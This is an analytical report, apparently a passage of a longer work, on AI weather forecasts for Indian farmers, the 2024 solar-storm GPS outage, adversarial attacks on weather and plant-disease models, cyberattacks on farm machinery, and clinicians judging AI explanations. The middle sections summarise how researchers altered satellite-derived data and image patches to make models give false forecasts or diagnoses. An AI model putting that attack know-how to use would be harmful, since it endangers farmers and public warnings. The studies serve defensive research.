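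For 2025, the institute and Precision Development both cite one farmer, Parasnath Tiwari of Madhya Pradesh. He said the forecast gave him confidence that the season would be long enough, so he prepared earlier and switched to more profitable crops. His account shows how a forecast can help, but not how often the forecasts helped the 38 million farmers who were sent them. When the institute announced the results, its researchers had not yet surveyed farmers about how many had read the messages or acted on them.

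The economist Michael Kremer estimated that such forecasts probably generate more than $100 for farmers for every dollar the government spends. Sending a text message costs very little, so even a small average gain could produce a high return. But Kremer helped lead the research and co-founded Precision Development, and his estimate is not a measurement of what farmers earned in 2025.

Measuring average income could also make a helpful forecast look harmful. Aitken and colleagues describe a farmer who earns 100 in a normal year and nothing in a drought. The chance of drought is 10% a year, so the farmer's average income is 90. With a forecast that identifies the years when the chance is 50%, the farmer buys insurance in those years. Average income then falls slightly, to 89.7, but income in a drought rises from 0 to 16, so a farmer who fears ruin is better off.

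For this reason the researchers prefer to count changed decisions. But farmers also change their plans in response to bad forecasts, so a changed decision indicates a benefit only if the forecast is well calibrated (events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time) and farmers understand it.

### The 2026 forecasts and a four-day error

In 2026 the IMD introduced its own AI forecasts of the monsoon's arrival, covering more than 3,000 sub-districts, with a stated error of about four days. That was an El Niño year, when unusually warm water in the tropical Pacific often weakens the monsoon. The IMD's separate national forecast predicted that the monsoon would reach Kerala on 26 May, but it came late.

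That miss was in a different forecast for different places, so it is not evidence against the sub-district system. A fair test would compare each sub-district's forecast with its own rain gauges and with what farmers there would have expected anyway. It would also separate short-range forecasts from long-range ones, because in the 2025 figures above, an error of four days would be poor a week ahead but good three weeks ahead.

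An average error also doesn't show whether the errors fall in the same direction. Suppose farmers in 1,000 sub-districts sow two days before the monsoon is predicted to start, and seed survives five days in dry soil. Every forecast is wrong by four days and is equally likely to be early or late. Where the rain comes four days later than predicted, the seed has waited six days and is lost. Where it comes four days early, farmers lose a little of the season but keep their seed.

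If the errors are independent, about 500 sub-districts lose their seed every year, and the number rarely falls outside 470 to 530. If the errors are all shared, all 1,000 sub-districts lose their seed in half of the years, and none do in the other half. The average loss and the average forecast error are the same in both cases, as in the earlier example of 1,000 farms. But if seed merchants hold enough spare seed for 600 sub-districts, everyone who loses their seed can resow in the first case, while in the second case 400 sub-districts can't resow in half of the years.

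Real errors fall between these extremes, because a single weather system can affect many districts. The stall of 2025 delayed the rains across much of central India, so a forecast that missed it would have been wrong over a large area. Human judgement can fail in the same way. According to the University of Chicago institute, the early arrival in the south led most people to expect an early monsoon in their own areas.

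Forecasting for smaller areas does not remove this risk if the same models produce every forecast. In 2025, 38 million farmers shared the forecasts for 28 squares, an average of about 1.4 million farmers per square. Probabilities offer some protection because farmers can respond to them differently. If the message gives a 60% chance that the monsoon will start this week, some farmers will sow and more cautious ones will wait, whereas a single date encourages everyone to sow at once.

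### How false observations could change a forecast

An attacker could try to give many farmers the same wrong forecast by corrupting the data that weather models start from. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) simulates such an attack on GenCast, which required too much computation for the Indian benchmark.

A weather model needs an estimate of current conditions at every point on a global grid, but satellites, balloons, ships and ground stations do not take readings at exactly those points. Weather centres therefore use data assimilation, in which software adjusts a recent short-range forecast to fit the new readings, allowing for likely errors in both. Satellites supply about 90% of the data. The resulting estimate always contains some uncertainty, which can hide small changes made by an attacker.

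Imgrund and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls the data from one satellite in polar orbit and has a copy of the forecasting model. Such a satellite can scan the whole Earth about every 12 hours, so the attacker can make small changes everywhere. About 100 weather satellites contribute to ECMWF's system, so each has an average influence of roughly 1%. The researchers set a stricter limit, allowing the attack to add noise of at most 0.25% of the standard deviation of the background error, the typical gap between the short-range forecast and the finished map.

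Like the attacks on medical scans, this attack uses the gradient, which is difficult to calculate for GenCast. GenCast predicts the weather 12 hours ahead by refining random noise in 40 steps, guided by the two latest weather maps. It then uses its own prediction to produce the next one. A two-day forecast takes four rounds, or 160 steps, and tracing the gradient back through all of them would require too much computing. Imgrund and colleagues replaced the 40 steps in each round with two, one at a high noise level and one at a low one.

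Their software then worked out which changes to the starting maps would bring the forecast closer to the false event, and made those changes. It adjusted them so that, for each weather variable, they averaged zero and stayed within the noise limit. It ran this cycle 50 times.

The researchers tried to produce false two-day forecasts of extreme weather for 100 populated places on randomly chosen dates in 2022. They counted a change as extreme if it passed a threshold based on the largest 1% of yearly deviations from normal.

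| False event | Added noise needed on average | Average change at the 0.25% limit | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong wind | about 0.08% | 30.7 m/s, averaged over 12 hours | 3.07% |
| Heat | about 0.08% | 24.6 °C | 2.96% |
| Heavy rain | below 0.05% | 221 mm in 12 hours | 0.20% |

So little noise was enough because, as with the medical scans, many tiny changes all pushed in the same direction, across more than five million values in each map. The experiments limited the size of the added noise, not the number of values it changed, although the paper's abstract describes the attack as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements.

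The attack could also hide real events. With changes made two and a half days before each event's peak, GenCast no longer predicted heavy rain from Cyclone Amphan, which struck India, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka in 2020. Its forecast track for Hurricane Katrina moved away from New Orleans. In a test on the European heat wave of 2006, the attack overshot and produced forecast temperatures of 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea.

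The detection figures in the table come from a statistical test of whether the map contains more noise than it should. Imgrund and colleagues gave the defender an unrealistic advantage by assuming that the normal amount of noise was constant and known exactly. The test still missed nearly all the attacks, but it caught two older methods more than 95% of the time in most cases because they needed much more noise for the same effect.

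However, the test measures only the total amount of noise. Changes designed to produce a storm in one place may form a pattern that a different test could detect. The low detection rates are strong evidence against this defence but don't prove that every defence would fail.

### A second attack, with larger changes

In December 2025, Arif, Chen and colleagues described an attack on FourCastNet, an earlier AI weather model, in *Forecasting Fails*. They also assumed full access to the model, and they directly altered its starting weather maps to try to make its 24-hour forecast resemble conditions five days after the starting point.

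An attack that could change all 20 weather variables brought the temperature forecast closer to the false target than to the real weather. Changing only the temperature near the ground gave similar results. To make the tampering harder to notice, Arif and colleagues then confined the changes to a region covering part of South America and penalised jumps between neighbouring points. The forecast changed in that region, but its temperatures still did not match the target. They suggest that the model mixes information between regions, which dilutes a local change.

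The paper describes the changes as smaller than random noise that FourCastNet tolerates well. Its measure supports this only when averaged over all 20 variables, and the attack altered just one, a temperature variable. By the paper's formula, the typical change to each temperature value in the global attack was about 2.5 times the size of the random noise. Within the South American region, it was about twice the size. Changes that large would be much easier to notice than those in the attack on GenCast. The study is stronger evidence that attackers could steer FourCastNet's forecasts than that they could do so secretly.

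### Could it happen to India's forecasts?

An attacker would have little trouble getting the model, because Google and ECMWF have published NeuralGCM and AIFS. Publication also allowed researchers to test the models on decades of Indian monsoons at low cost. Keeping a model secret would slow an attacker down considerably. Imgrund and colleagues estimate that an attacker who had to learn by trial and error from a service that issues a forecast every 12 hours would need about 500 days to make 1,000 attempts.

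Controlling a satellite's data is much harder. An attacker would need an insider, a way into a ground station or the transmissions, or the cooperation of a government that operates the satellite. Arif and colleagues cite a 2014 cyberattack on the US weather agency NOAA that temporarily disrupted its satellite images. The incident shows intruders can reach such systems, but interrupting a feed is far easier than altering it precisely without anyone noticing.

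Both attacks altered the finished map, so neither study tested the processing between the satellite and the model. Weather centres check whether each reading agrees with its neighbours, earlier readings and the best available estimate, and then combine it with data from other sources in a step called assimilation. Imgrund and colleagues argue that their noise limit accounts for this processing, and that the usual checks are designed to catch natural faults, not changes made to pass them. But an attacker would still have to find false readings that produce the intended map after all that processing, which is harder than altering the map directly.

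Human forecasters would probably question a forecast of 5 to 10 °C in the middle of a heat wave, but they might accept the false forecast for Cyclone Amphan, in which the storm released its rain over the sea and weakened plausibly. Comparing AI forecasts with traditional physics-based ones could expose the difference, but only if the weather service does so routinely. Checking only forecasts of extreme weather would miss an attack that hides a storm. Even a clear disagreement would not prove tampering, because the AI forecast is sometimes the correct one.

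India's blend has other features that help protect it, though its designers did not add them for security. In 2025, NeuralGCM started from an American weather centre's map and AIFS from a European one, so changes designed for one model and map might not work on the other. The third source, the rain-gauge history, can't be altered by false satellite data, and it matters more in the later weeks, when the AI models are less accurate. An attacker would also have to tamper with the data repeatedly, because each weekly update starts from new data. Both published attacks targeted weather one to two and a half days ahead, not an onset several weeks away.

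These are reasons to expect the blend to be harder to manipulate, but nobody has confirmed this by attacking it. The first week's forecast is probably the most exposed, because the AI models have the most influence there and farmers may be about to sow. Someone who wanted to mislead those farmers would find it easier to send them false text messages that appear to come from the ministry than to interfere with a satellite.

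## Farm machines that lose their position or misread a crop

Farm machines also rely on satellites for steering. In May 2024 a solar storm disrupted satellite positioning in the middle of corn planting, and tractors stopped across the American Midwest. This is a well-documented case of one shared input failing on thousands of farms at once, although it was not an AI failure, because automatic steering mostly doesn't use machine learning. Machines that tell crops from weeds, or healthy leaves from diseased ones, do use it. The published attacks on such models described here were tested on stored photographs, but even without an attack, the models can lose much of their accuracy in an unfamiliar field.

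### How the machines work

A satellite receiver calculates its position from how long signals take to arrive from several satellites. The ionosphere, a layer of charged gas high in the atmosphere, delays those signals by varying amounts, so an uncorrected position can be wrong by metres. Real-time kinematic positioning (RTK) removes most of this error with a second receiver at a fixed point nearby. Because that receiver's true location is known, it can work out the error and radio a correction to the tractor, which can then plant to within centimetres.

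The steering software compares the corrected position with a stored line across the field and turns the wheels to close the gap. It uses geometry and a feedback rule rather than a model trained on data, so the tractor will follow a false position as precisely as a true one.

On a sprayer with cameras, a trained model labels each part of the image as crop, weed or soil, and a controller opens the nozzle above a weed. Commands to nozzles, valves and motors travel over a Controller Area Network (CAN) bus, the shared wiring through which a tractor and its attached equipment exchange messages. Many machines also have a data link to the maker's servers, which helps farmers and dealers diagnose faults and monitor the machine's work remotely.

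### The solar storm of May 2024

RTK works only if the tractor and the fixed receiver have nearly the same signal delay. From 10 to 12 May 2024, solar eruptions disturbed the ionosphere so much that their delays could differ and change quickly, which made the corrections unreliable. Terry Griffin, an agricultural economist at Kansas State University, notes in a slide presentation that severe disturbance can also prevent a receiver from locking on to the signal, which leaves the tractor with no position. The worst disruption lasted about six hours, according to Live Science's *May 2024 solar storm cost $500 million in damages to farmers*, but conditions stayed unsettled for up to two days, with errors of up to 10 metres.

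404 Media's *Solar Storm Knocks Out Tractor GPS Systems During Peak Planting Season* reports that a chain of John Deere dealerships warned farmers that the accuracy of some systems was "extremely compromised". Kevin Kenney, a Nebraska farmer, said tractors were shut down at the ends of the fields.

Farmers stopped planting, even though their tractors could still drive, because the machines that tend and harvest the crop later in the season follow the lines stored at planting. The dealer expected that the rows would not match those lines, according to Engadget's *The geomagnetic storm is a nightmare for farmers*. A farmer who kept planting might have discovered the mismatch only months later, when a sprayer or harvester ran over the crop.

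Many farmers first suspected a mechanical fault and found out from friends that it wasn't, according to MPR News' *Gannon solar storm cost corn growers a billion dollars* (2026). The US Space Weather Prediction Center had warned airlines and electricity companies about the storm, but its scientists did not know how much the storm would affect farms. The previous major storm was in 2003, when less than 10% of industrial farm equipment relied on GPS. By 2024, farmers used GPS-reliant equipment on about 70% of planted acres.

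The sun had also been unusually quiet while the technology spread. *Could last year's Gannon space storm and GNSS outage impact farmers again?* (Klaudt, 2025) reports Griffin's view that the storm was not an anomaly, because the previous solar cycle had fewer sunspots and eruptions. The steering systems had therefore never been tested in such a storm, despite two decades of successful use on thousands of farms, much like the one-season trial of 1,000 farms described earlier.

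### Estimating the loss

News reports give the cost as $500 million, $565 million or more than $1 billion. All of these figures come from models, since nobody counted the lost corn. Griffin, in *SpaceWx Economics*, sets out the calculation:

loss per farm = hours lost × acres planted per hour × bushels lost per acre × price per bushel

A planter 40 feet wide covers about 21.2 acres an hour. In Illinois, corn planted in the week of the storm yields about 199 bushels an acre, and corn planted three weeks later yields about 150. If a farm loses four hours of planting and plants those acres three weeks later, it loses about $16,500 at a price of $4 a bushel (4 hours × 21.2 acres an hour × 48.7 bushels an acre × $4 a bushel).

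A four-hour outage can delay planting by three weeks. If a farmer plants the missed land the next morning, the land due for planting then is pushed back, and so on to the end of the season. The cost depends on when the farm's last acres are planted. Across 12 Midwestern states, the total is $282 million if that is one week after the storm, $988 million if it is two weeks, and $1.7 billion if it is three.

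These totals assume that 75% of the farms with satellite guidance used a vulnerable correction system. If the share is 25% and the planters are smaller, the loss after a one-week delay falls to about $70 million. Griffin's *Impact of the Gannon Storm on corn* gives a range of $53 million to $1.29 billion under other scenarios.

*How Will the GPS Outage on May 10 Affect US Farm Profitability?* (farmdoc daily) cites a model, based on the 2011 season, in which losing half a day of planting in late April cost a farm $2,684. As a rough check, multiplying that by the 118,735 farms in Griffin's largest scenario gives about $319 million, before any adjustment for prices, machinery or the later date. A loss of a few hundred million dollars is therefore easier to defend than one of more than a billion, which requires both a high share of vulnerable farms and a delay of over two weeks. Bad weather could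 have made the delays longer, because several states were already behind schedule (Griffin, Knipp and colleagues, 2025). But farmers who worked late to catch up would have lost less, and those whose fields were too wet to plant that day lost nothing to the outage.

### The missing fallback

Farmers with mechanical row markers avoided the problem, according to Farm Progress. A marker is an arm on the planter that scratches a line in the soil for the driver to follow on the next pass. Satellite steering made markers unnecessary, and Griffin says manufacturers could then build wider planters. The farms that had gained the most speed from satellites were therefore less able to work without them. Michelle O'Connor, who grows corn in Minnesota, told MPR News that her John Deere has no switch for planting manually.

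Steering by eye works poorly for some crops, such as peanuts. They grow underground, so the machine that digs them up has to follow the planted row closely. Griffin, Thompson and Porter put the yield penalty for planting peanuts without RTK at 11%. Waiting for the signal is better if the delay will cause a smaller loss, but *How the sun threatens your nuts* explains that the loss from delay grows as the season goes on. The farmer also has to guess how long the outage will last.

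Warning farmers about the storm would have been a cheap way to help them. They could have planted for longer before it arrived, and would not have wasted time looking for a broken part. Experts told MPR News in 2026 that there had been no widespread upgrades to prevent a repeat. Griffin expects that similar storms could occur as the current solar cycle declines or near the peak of the next one.

### Deliberate interference

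People can cause the same failure on purpose. A jammer drowns out the weak satellite signal with noise on the same frequency, while a spoofer sends a false signal that makes the receiver report the wrong position. Unlike the solar storm, which was a safety failure, jamming is a security failure, even when it is aimed at drones rather than tractors. A farmer in the cab may be unable to tell a solar storm from jamming.

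Electronic warfare routinely disrupts GPS on Ukrainian farms. In the 2026 edition of Aggeek's yearly survey on digital farming, 89% of respondents named electronic warfare and GPS disruption as the main obstacle to precision farming. Their farms cover nearly 7% of the country's agricultural land. In the past, the main barriers were the cost of equipment and a shortage of skills. Farmers still use the technology, but they increasingly want systems that keep working when the signal is unstable or recover quickly after losing it. The survey is good evidence that jamming affects working farms, but the 89% figure reflects opinions and doesn't measure how many hours or how much of the harvest farmers lost.

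GPS interference also affects farms in countries that are not at war. In October 2026, Poland, Estonia, Finland and Latvia asked the EU to count it and other hybrid threats as *force majeure* in the farm subsidy rules for 2028 to 2034, according to European Pravda's *СМИ*. *Force majeure* is an event outside a farmer's control that excuses a failure to meet certain obligations. Without such a rule, if jamming kept a farmer from working the land as required, the farmer might lose a payment or face a penalty.

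The four countries were too late to change the article, so they proposed wording for the preamble. A preamble guides how officials interpret EU law but does not create rights, so farmers could still have to argue their case. The proposal would not make the signal more reliable, but it would move part of the cost from the farmer to the public, which is reasonable when neither the farmer nor the tractor's maker can stop the jamming.

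### Patches that mislead a plant disease detector

A machine can have its exact position and still misread the crop in front of it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgroPatch AutoStrike for adversarial patch attacks on plant disease detection models*, tested whether small altered squares in a photograph could make a model misidentify disease in cassava, a staple root crop. They used a public collection of 21,397 photographs from Uganda, most of them taken by farmers. Experts had labelled each photograph as showing a healthy plant or one of four problems.

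The main targets were vision transformers, models that divide a picture into squares and learn how strongly each square should influence the others. Each picture had 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels. The attack changed up to four of them, about 2% of the picture, using the model's gradients much as the attacks on medical scans did. It favoured squares that were evenly coloured, mostly green and influential in the model's decision.

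| Model | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Four patches in random positions | Four patches in chosen positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 73.5% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| DeepViT | 70.6% | 7.4% | 6.1% |
| SimpleViT | 75.0% | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| DeiT | 71.1% | 28.9% | 25.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.1% | 41.4% | 38.8% |

According to the abstract, four patches reduced the accuracy of most of the models to nearly zero. ViT-S and a sixth model, ViT-Tiny, did fall that far, with ViT-Tiny at 1%, but ViT-B still got more than a third of the photographs right. The paper's main contribution, a method for choosing where to place the patches, improved on random placement by less than four percentage points. Most of the lost accuracy came from what the attack painted in the patches, regardless of their position.

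Wu and colleagues tested the attack only digitally, by changing pixels in stored photographs, and they acknowledge that this leaves out print quality, camera distance, viewing angle and moving leaves. One patch cut ViT-B's accuracy from 85.1% to 67.7%, but even a simulated rotation of 15 degrees brought it back up to 72.7%, recovering more than a quarter of the loss. They also leave for future work a universal patch that would fool the model in many photographs. An attacker putting a sticker on a plant would need such a patch, because the sticker has to be ready before the camera takes the picture.

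The attacker also needs the model, or one that fails in the same way. Patches made using two of the other transformers barely affected ViT-B, which kept about 84% accuracy or more. They worked much better on some older designs, cutting ResNet-34's accuracy from 72% to 17%. An attack prepared on one company's product could therefore fail on another's.

Research on such attacks began with easier pictures. Luo, Li and Zheng (2021), in *A Study of Adversarial Attacks and Detection*, describe their work as the first on plant disease models. Using 3,171 photographs of apple leaves, they sharply reduced the accuracy of four widely used models by making changes across the whole image, altering each pixel by at most 4 of its 255 brightness levels. In their scenario, an attacker intercepts a photograph on its way from a farmer's phone to an online diagnosis service. This is more practical than a sticker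 because the attacker can see the picture before changing it. They also found that a separate detector could catch the altered images if it used suitable features of the model's internal activity.

People have less motive to fool a tool that diagnoses crops than one that handles medical billing. A farmer who uploads a picture of a sick plant wants the right answer, and an outsider would gain little from causing a wrong one. Fraud would become more attractive if crop insurers began to settle claims from photographs without sending an inspector.

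### Ordinary changes between fields

The models that Luo and colleagues attacked had correctly classified 99.67% to 100% of unaltered apple leaf pictures. Those pictures came from PlantVillage, a collection made largely of single leaves photographed against a plain background. On the cassava photographs from real gardens, accuracy before any attack was only 71% to 85%. The crops and models differ, so the gap does not measure the effect of moving from laboratory to field photographs, but it does show that a near-perfect score on tidy pictures may be a poor guide to accuracy in a field.

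Even the 71% score is only 10 percentage points higher than a program would get by answering "mosaic" every time, because cassava mosaic disease accounts for 61% of the test photographs.

Ilyas, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Overcoming field variability*, trained models to separate beans from weeds using pictures from one South Korean field, then tested them there and in four other fields. They scored each model by dividing the area where its labels and the correct ones overlap by the total area that either covers, so 100% is a perfect match. One standard model scored 79.6% in the field it was trained on and 68.9%, 59.3%, 54.3% and 40.4% in the others. Some crops were mislabelled as weeds, which could lead an automatic sprayer to kill the beans.

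This is dataset shift. The fields differed in weed density and in whether the beans grew on ridges or flat ground. The researchers also took the training pictures by hand and the others from a moving platform, so the figures may overstate the effect of the field alone. However, a farmer who buys a moving sprayer would face both changes together.

Some designs that did better in the training field did worse in one or more of the others, so a buyer who compares products by the makers' own test results could choose the wrong one. Adapting the model to the new fields helped more than changing its design. When Ilyas and colleagues let their model learn from unlabelled pictures of the new fields and varied the training images more as training went on, it scored between 81% and 91% in three of them. It scored only 60% in the fourth, where even a version trained on labelled pictures from every field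 scored only 69%.

Unfamiliar fields are a larger risk to farmers today than deliberate attacks. If an attacker could reach one photograph in every 100 and did as much damage to accuracy on those photographs as the four patches did to ViT-B's, average accuracy would fall by less than half a percentage point. In the bean study, the standard model's score fell by between 11 and 39 points, on the study's own scale, when the model was moved to a new field. This can happen every time a machine goes somewhere its training pictures did not cover. An attack would matter more if it reached many farms through one diagnosis service, but a maker's failure to test its model in fields like the customer's is a more urgent problem than stickers.

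### Tampering with the machine

An intruder who can send commands to the machine can interfere with it without misleading its camera. Freyhof, Grispos and colleagues (2025) modelled an attack on a fertiliser applicator in a hypothetical 100-acre Nebraska corn field in *Investigating The Implications of Cyberattacks Against Precision Agricultural Equipment*. The farmer applies a quarter of the nitrogen at planting and the rest during the season. The attacker changes only the later application, by sending false rates over the CAN bus.

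In one scenario, some acres received half of their in-season dose and others up to double. Total fertiliser use was only 24 pounds more than planned, out of about 11,000, so a farmer who checked the total would not have noticed the problem. The harvest fell by 1,740 bushels, or 10%, and profit fell by $13,129. In a more severe scenario, most of the field received 45% of its dose and two strips received 280%. Total use again barely changed, but the harvest fell by 4,291 bushels, about a quarter.

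The study probably overestimates the losses. In its model, many acres that received their full dose at planting and half of the later one yielded only 100 bushels, the same as land with no fertiliser. The study also used a corn price of $7.53 a bushel. At the $4 that Griffin used for the solar storm, the first scenario would cost about $7,000. A screen in the cab usually shows how much fertiliser the machine is applying, so the driver might also stop the attack early, unless the intruder could falsify that reading too.

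More importantly, Freyhof and colleagues assumed that the attacker had already broken into the tractor, based on earlier research in which people took control of road vehicles remotely. Published work on tractors partly supports this assumption. *A Review of Cybersecurity Incidents in the Food and Agriculture Sector* (Kulkarni, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes two sets of findings by a researcher known as Sick Codes. In 2021 he reported flaws in John Deere's apps and website that could expose the names and addresses of equipment owners. In 2022 he demonstrated a way to take full control of the computer behind the touchscreen on several models.

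Neither finding shows that someone could steer or reprogram thousands of tractors over the internet, because the first concerned customer data and the second concerned the machine's own screen. The touchscreen method could also have a legitimate use, letting farmers get past software locks that stop them from repairing their own equipment. A security measure that blocks owners as well as thieves can leave a farmer waiting for a dealer during planting.

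Flaws in farm machinery may go unfixed for a long time. Riashy (2026), in *Cybersecurity and Operational Resiliency Challenges in Agriculture*, a white paper from the security company NCC Group, notes that these machines can remain in use for decades, often have poor connections and must work with equipment from other brands. A manufacturer may struggle to update a tractor that is rarely online, or to test the update with every implement a farmer might attach. NCC Group sells security services, so it has an interest in highlighting such problems, but these conditions are familiar to farmers.

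### Thirty cyber incidents, none of them attributed to AI

Kulkarni and colleagues collected 30 publicly documented entries on actual attacks on the food supply between July 2011 and April 2023. Some entries cover several incidents at one company, and none describes an attack on an AI model or an attacker who used AI. The researchers attribute 17 entries to ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Most of the rest were data breaches, other malicious software or floods of traffic that knocked a website offline.

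Few of the entries are about farms. The list includes Target, McDonald's and Wendy's, and the John Deere entry covers research by Sick Codes rather than an attack. In the clearest farm case, an unnamed American farm lost $9 million in January 2021 after intruders used stolen administrator credentials and its operations temporarily shut down. In April 2023, an attack on water controllers in the Jordan Valley stopped them from irrigating fields for a day. Other attacks reached farmers through suppliers. Crystal Valley, a Minnesota cooperative, could not mix fertiliser or complete orders for livestock feed after a ransomware attack in September 2021.

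The review's table of financial losses includes some ransoms that victims never paid. It lists $40 million for an international food company that refused the demand and restored its systems from backups.

AI's absence from the list is only weak evidence about the present. The review ends in April 2023, before chatbots had spread widely among farmers, and AI has since become better at finding flaws in software. Many incidents also stay private. Verizon's yearly reports, which Kulkarni and colleagues cite, counted 397 security incidents in the sector between 2015 and 2023 but did not give enough detail to show what caused each one. Failures of recognition are less likely to reach any such list than lost files, which a company usually notices. A farmer whose sprayer misses weeds may blame the weather or the chemical.

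The solar storm did its damage at a time of year when criminals also have good reason to attack. The FBI has warned that attacks on farms are more likely during planting and harvest, when delays harm victims most and add to the pressure to pay. Backups and a way to work by hand reduce that pressure, whether or not AI is involved. In May 2020, ransomware hit the Agromart Group, a Canadian supplier of seed and fertiliser. The company switched to manual operation, kept trading and refused to pay, but the attackers then auctioned its stolen files.

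## Clinicians as the safeguard: explanations and loss of skill

Most of the medical systems described so far rely on a clinician to catch their errors, such as those in a sepsis alert, a scan report or a chatbot's note. That works only if clinicians can tell when the advice is wrong and can still do the job without it. Developers offer explanations to help clinicians judge the advice, but these have been tested mostly in experiments with written cases and stored images. The evidence that clinicians lose skill comes from real patients and is disputed. Missed errors and lost skill are both safety problems, and an attacker could also exploit them.

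### How software explains an answer

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect a model's output. In the simplest version, software calculates how much the score for a disease would change if each pixel alone became slightly brighter. It then shows the pixels with the largest values, positive or negative, as bright spots. Together these values form a gradient, and attackers use the same kind of gradient to alter scans.

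The four-pixel tumour model described earlier has weights of 2, −1, 1 and −2. Its saliency map is therefore 2, 1, 1 and 2 for every patient, with or without a tumour. The map shows which pixels the score is sensitive to, but not what the model detected there or whether its output is correct. Real networks produce a different map for each image, but a bright patch over a lung could still mean that the model responded to fluid, a rib or a wire across the chest.

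For models that use patient records, feature-attribution methods give each item a share of the score. SHAP, a widely used method, starts from a typical patient and adds the real patient's features one at a time, in different orders:

attribution of a feature = average, over all orders, of (score after adding it − score before adding it)

Suppose a model estimates that a typical patient has a 10% risk of getting worse. The risk is 20% with a fever alone, 30% with low blood pressure alone and 60% with both. Fever adds 10 points if it is counted first and 30 if it is counted second, so its attribution is the average, 20. Low blood pressure adds 20 or 40, so its attribution is 30. The two attributions add up to the full 50-point rise.

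A doctor might conclude that the model's estimate would be 20 points lower without the fever, but it would be 30 points lower. The attribution also doesn't show whether the model is right to treat fever as a warning sign. Another common method, LIME, makes many small changes to the inputs and fits a simple formula to the model's answers. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) notes that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction.

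### A test with deliberately biased advice

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2023) was a randomised experiment that tested whether explanations help clinicians reject bad advice from AI. The participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Most cases came with a prediction from an AI model. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians also saw explanations and 231 did not.

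The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models that made the predictions. One tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations exposed such faults, for example by highlighting low bone density, a sign of age rather than pneumonia.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how much each kind of advice changed that figure, in percentage points.

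| Advice | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Explanations recovered only about 2.3 percentage points of the accuracy that clinicians lost to biased AI advice. That gain could be due to chance, because the margin of error ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Even a gain of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians about 4 points less accurate than they were without AI.

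With explanations, the clinicians would diagnose more accurately on average than they did without the AI, as long as fewer than about one case in three involved biased advice. But a biased model concentrates its errors on particular groups of patients. A hospital's overall accuracy could rise while its patients over 80 received worse diagnoses than before.

The experiment was an online survey, so the clinicians could not examine a patient, order another test or ask a colleague. They also had little chance to learn how the model behaved. These limits may have made bad advice harder to reject than it would be on a ward, although clinicians on a busy ward would also have less time to study a heat map.

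### Experiments in which explanations helped

Later work mostly confirms that explanations add little to accuracy. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from May 2026, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map. The gain from adding the saliency map was not statistically significant.

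Some studies in the review report better results, but on different measures. In one, 118 participants without medical expertise rated counterfactual explanations higher than two other methods for understanding, trust and satisfaction. These explanations show how an image would have to change for the model to give a different answer. In another study, 97 clinicians rated saliency maps highly for trust. Neither result shows that people could tell good advice from bad, and extra trust is harmful when the advice is wrong. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

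*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found that explanations made people more accurate, but it included only cases in which the advice was correct. Explanations that persuaded people to accept any advice, right or wrong, would also have improved accuracy in this test. Life's *A technológia árnyoldala* (2026), a Hungarian news article, describes a test in which misleading AI explanations made 111 novice medical students less accurate. The students' confidence did not reliably indicate whether they were right.

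The reliability of explanations can also vary between hospitals. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* examined a system that rates surgeons' skill and explains its ratings. The study compared the explanations given to two groups of surgeons, who operated on prostate glands of different sizes. At one hospital the explanations were more reliable for one group, at a second they were equally reliable for both, and at a third they were more reliable for the other group. A hospital therefore cannot assume that explanations tested elsewhere will be as reliable for its own staff.

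### False reassurance and the case for simpler models

In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam made the best-known argument against relying on these explanation methods, in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. They argued that a heat map shows which parts of an image affected a model's prediction but leaves the doctor to guess why. Doctors tend to assume that the model used the features they would have looked for, so a plausible map reassures them whether or not the prediction is right. An odd map is also hard to use, because the fault may lie in the explanation rather than the prediction.

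Ghassemi and her colleagues therefore wanted hospitals to rely on thorough validation instead of explanations of individual decisions. Doctors already prescribe drugs whose workings they only partly understand, because trials have shown that the drugs are safe and effective.

One reply is that validation can miss a fault nobody thought to look for. Testers would find a bias against patients over 80 only if they broke down the results by age. Explanations can suggest what to check, and a developer who studies hundreds of maps is more likely to notice a pattern than a doctor who looks at a single map. In 2021, Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee used such maps to show that some COVID-19 models relied partly on text markers on the X-rays. Ghassemi and her colleagues also accepted that explanations can help developers and auditors, so the disagreement is mainly about using them at the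 bedside.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, proposed a different solution in 2019. An explanation that matched a complex model perfectly would be as complex as the model, so any simpler one must be wrong in some cases. She argued that developers should instead build models that people can read directly, at least for high-stakes decisions. A generalised additive model is one example:

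log-odds of death = constant + *f*(age) + *g*(blood pressure) + *h*(asthma) + …

Log-odds are a rescaled form of probability. Each function is a curve or a small table, so a doctor can see exactly how age or asthma changes the model's prediction. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described such a model for patients with pneumonia. It rated people with asthma as less likely to die, because hospitals had treated them more intensively. Doctors could see the mistake and remove the asthma term. A neural network could learn the same pattern without anyone noticing.

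Readable models are harder to build for scans, because a single pixel has no medical meaning. Even readable models need validation. The first Epic Sepsis Model was a simple logistic regression, yet it performed poorly at Michigan.

### Explanations as a target

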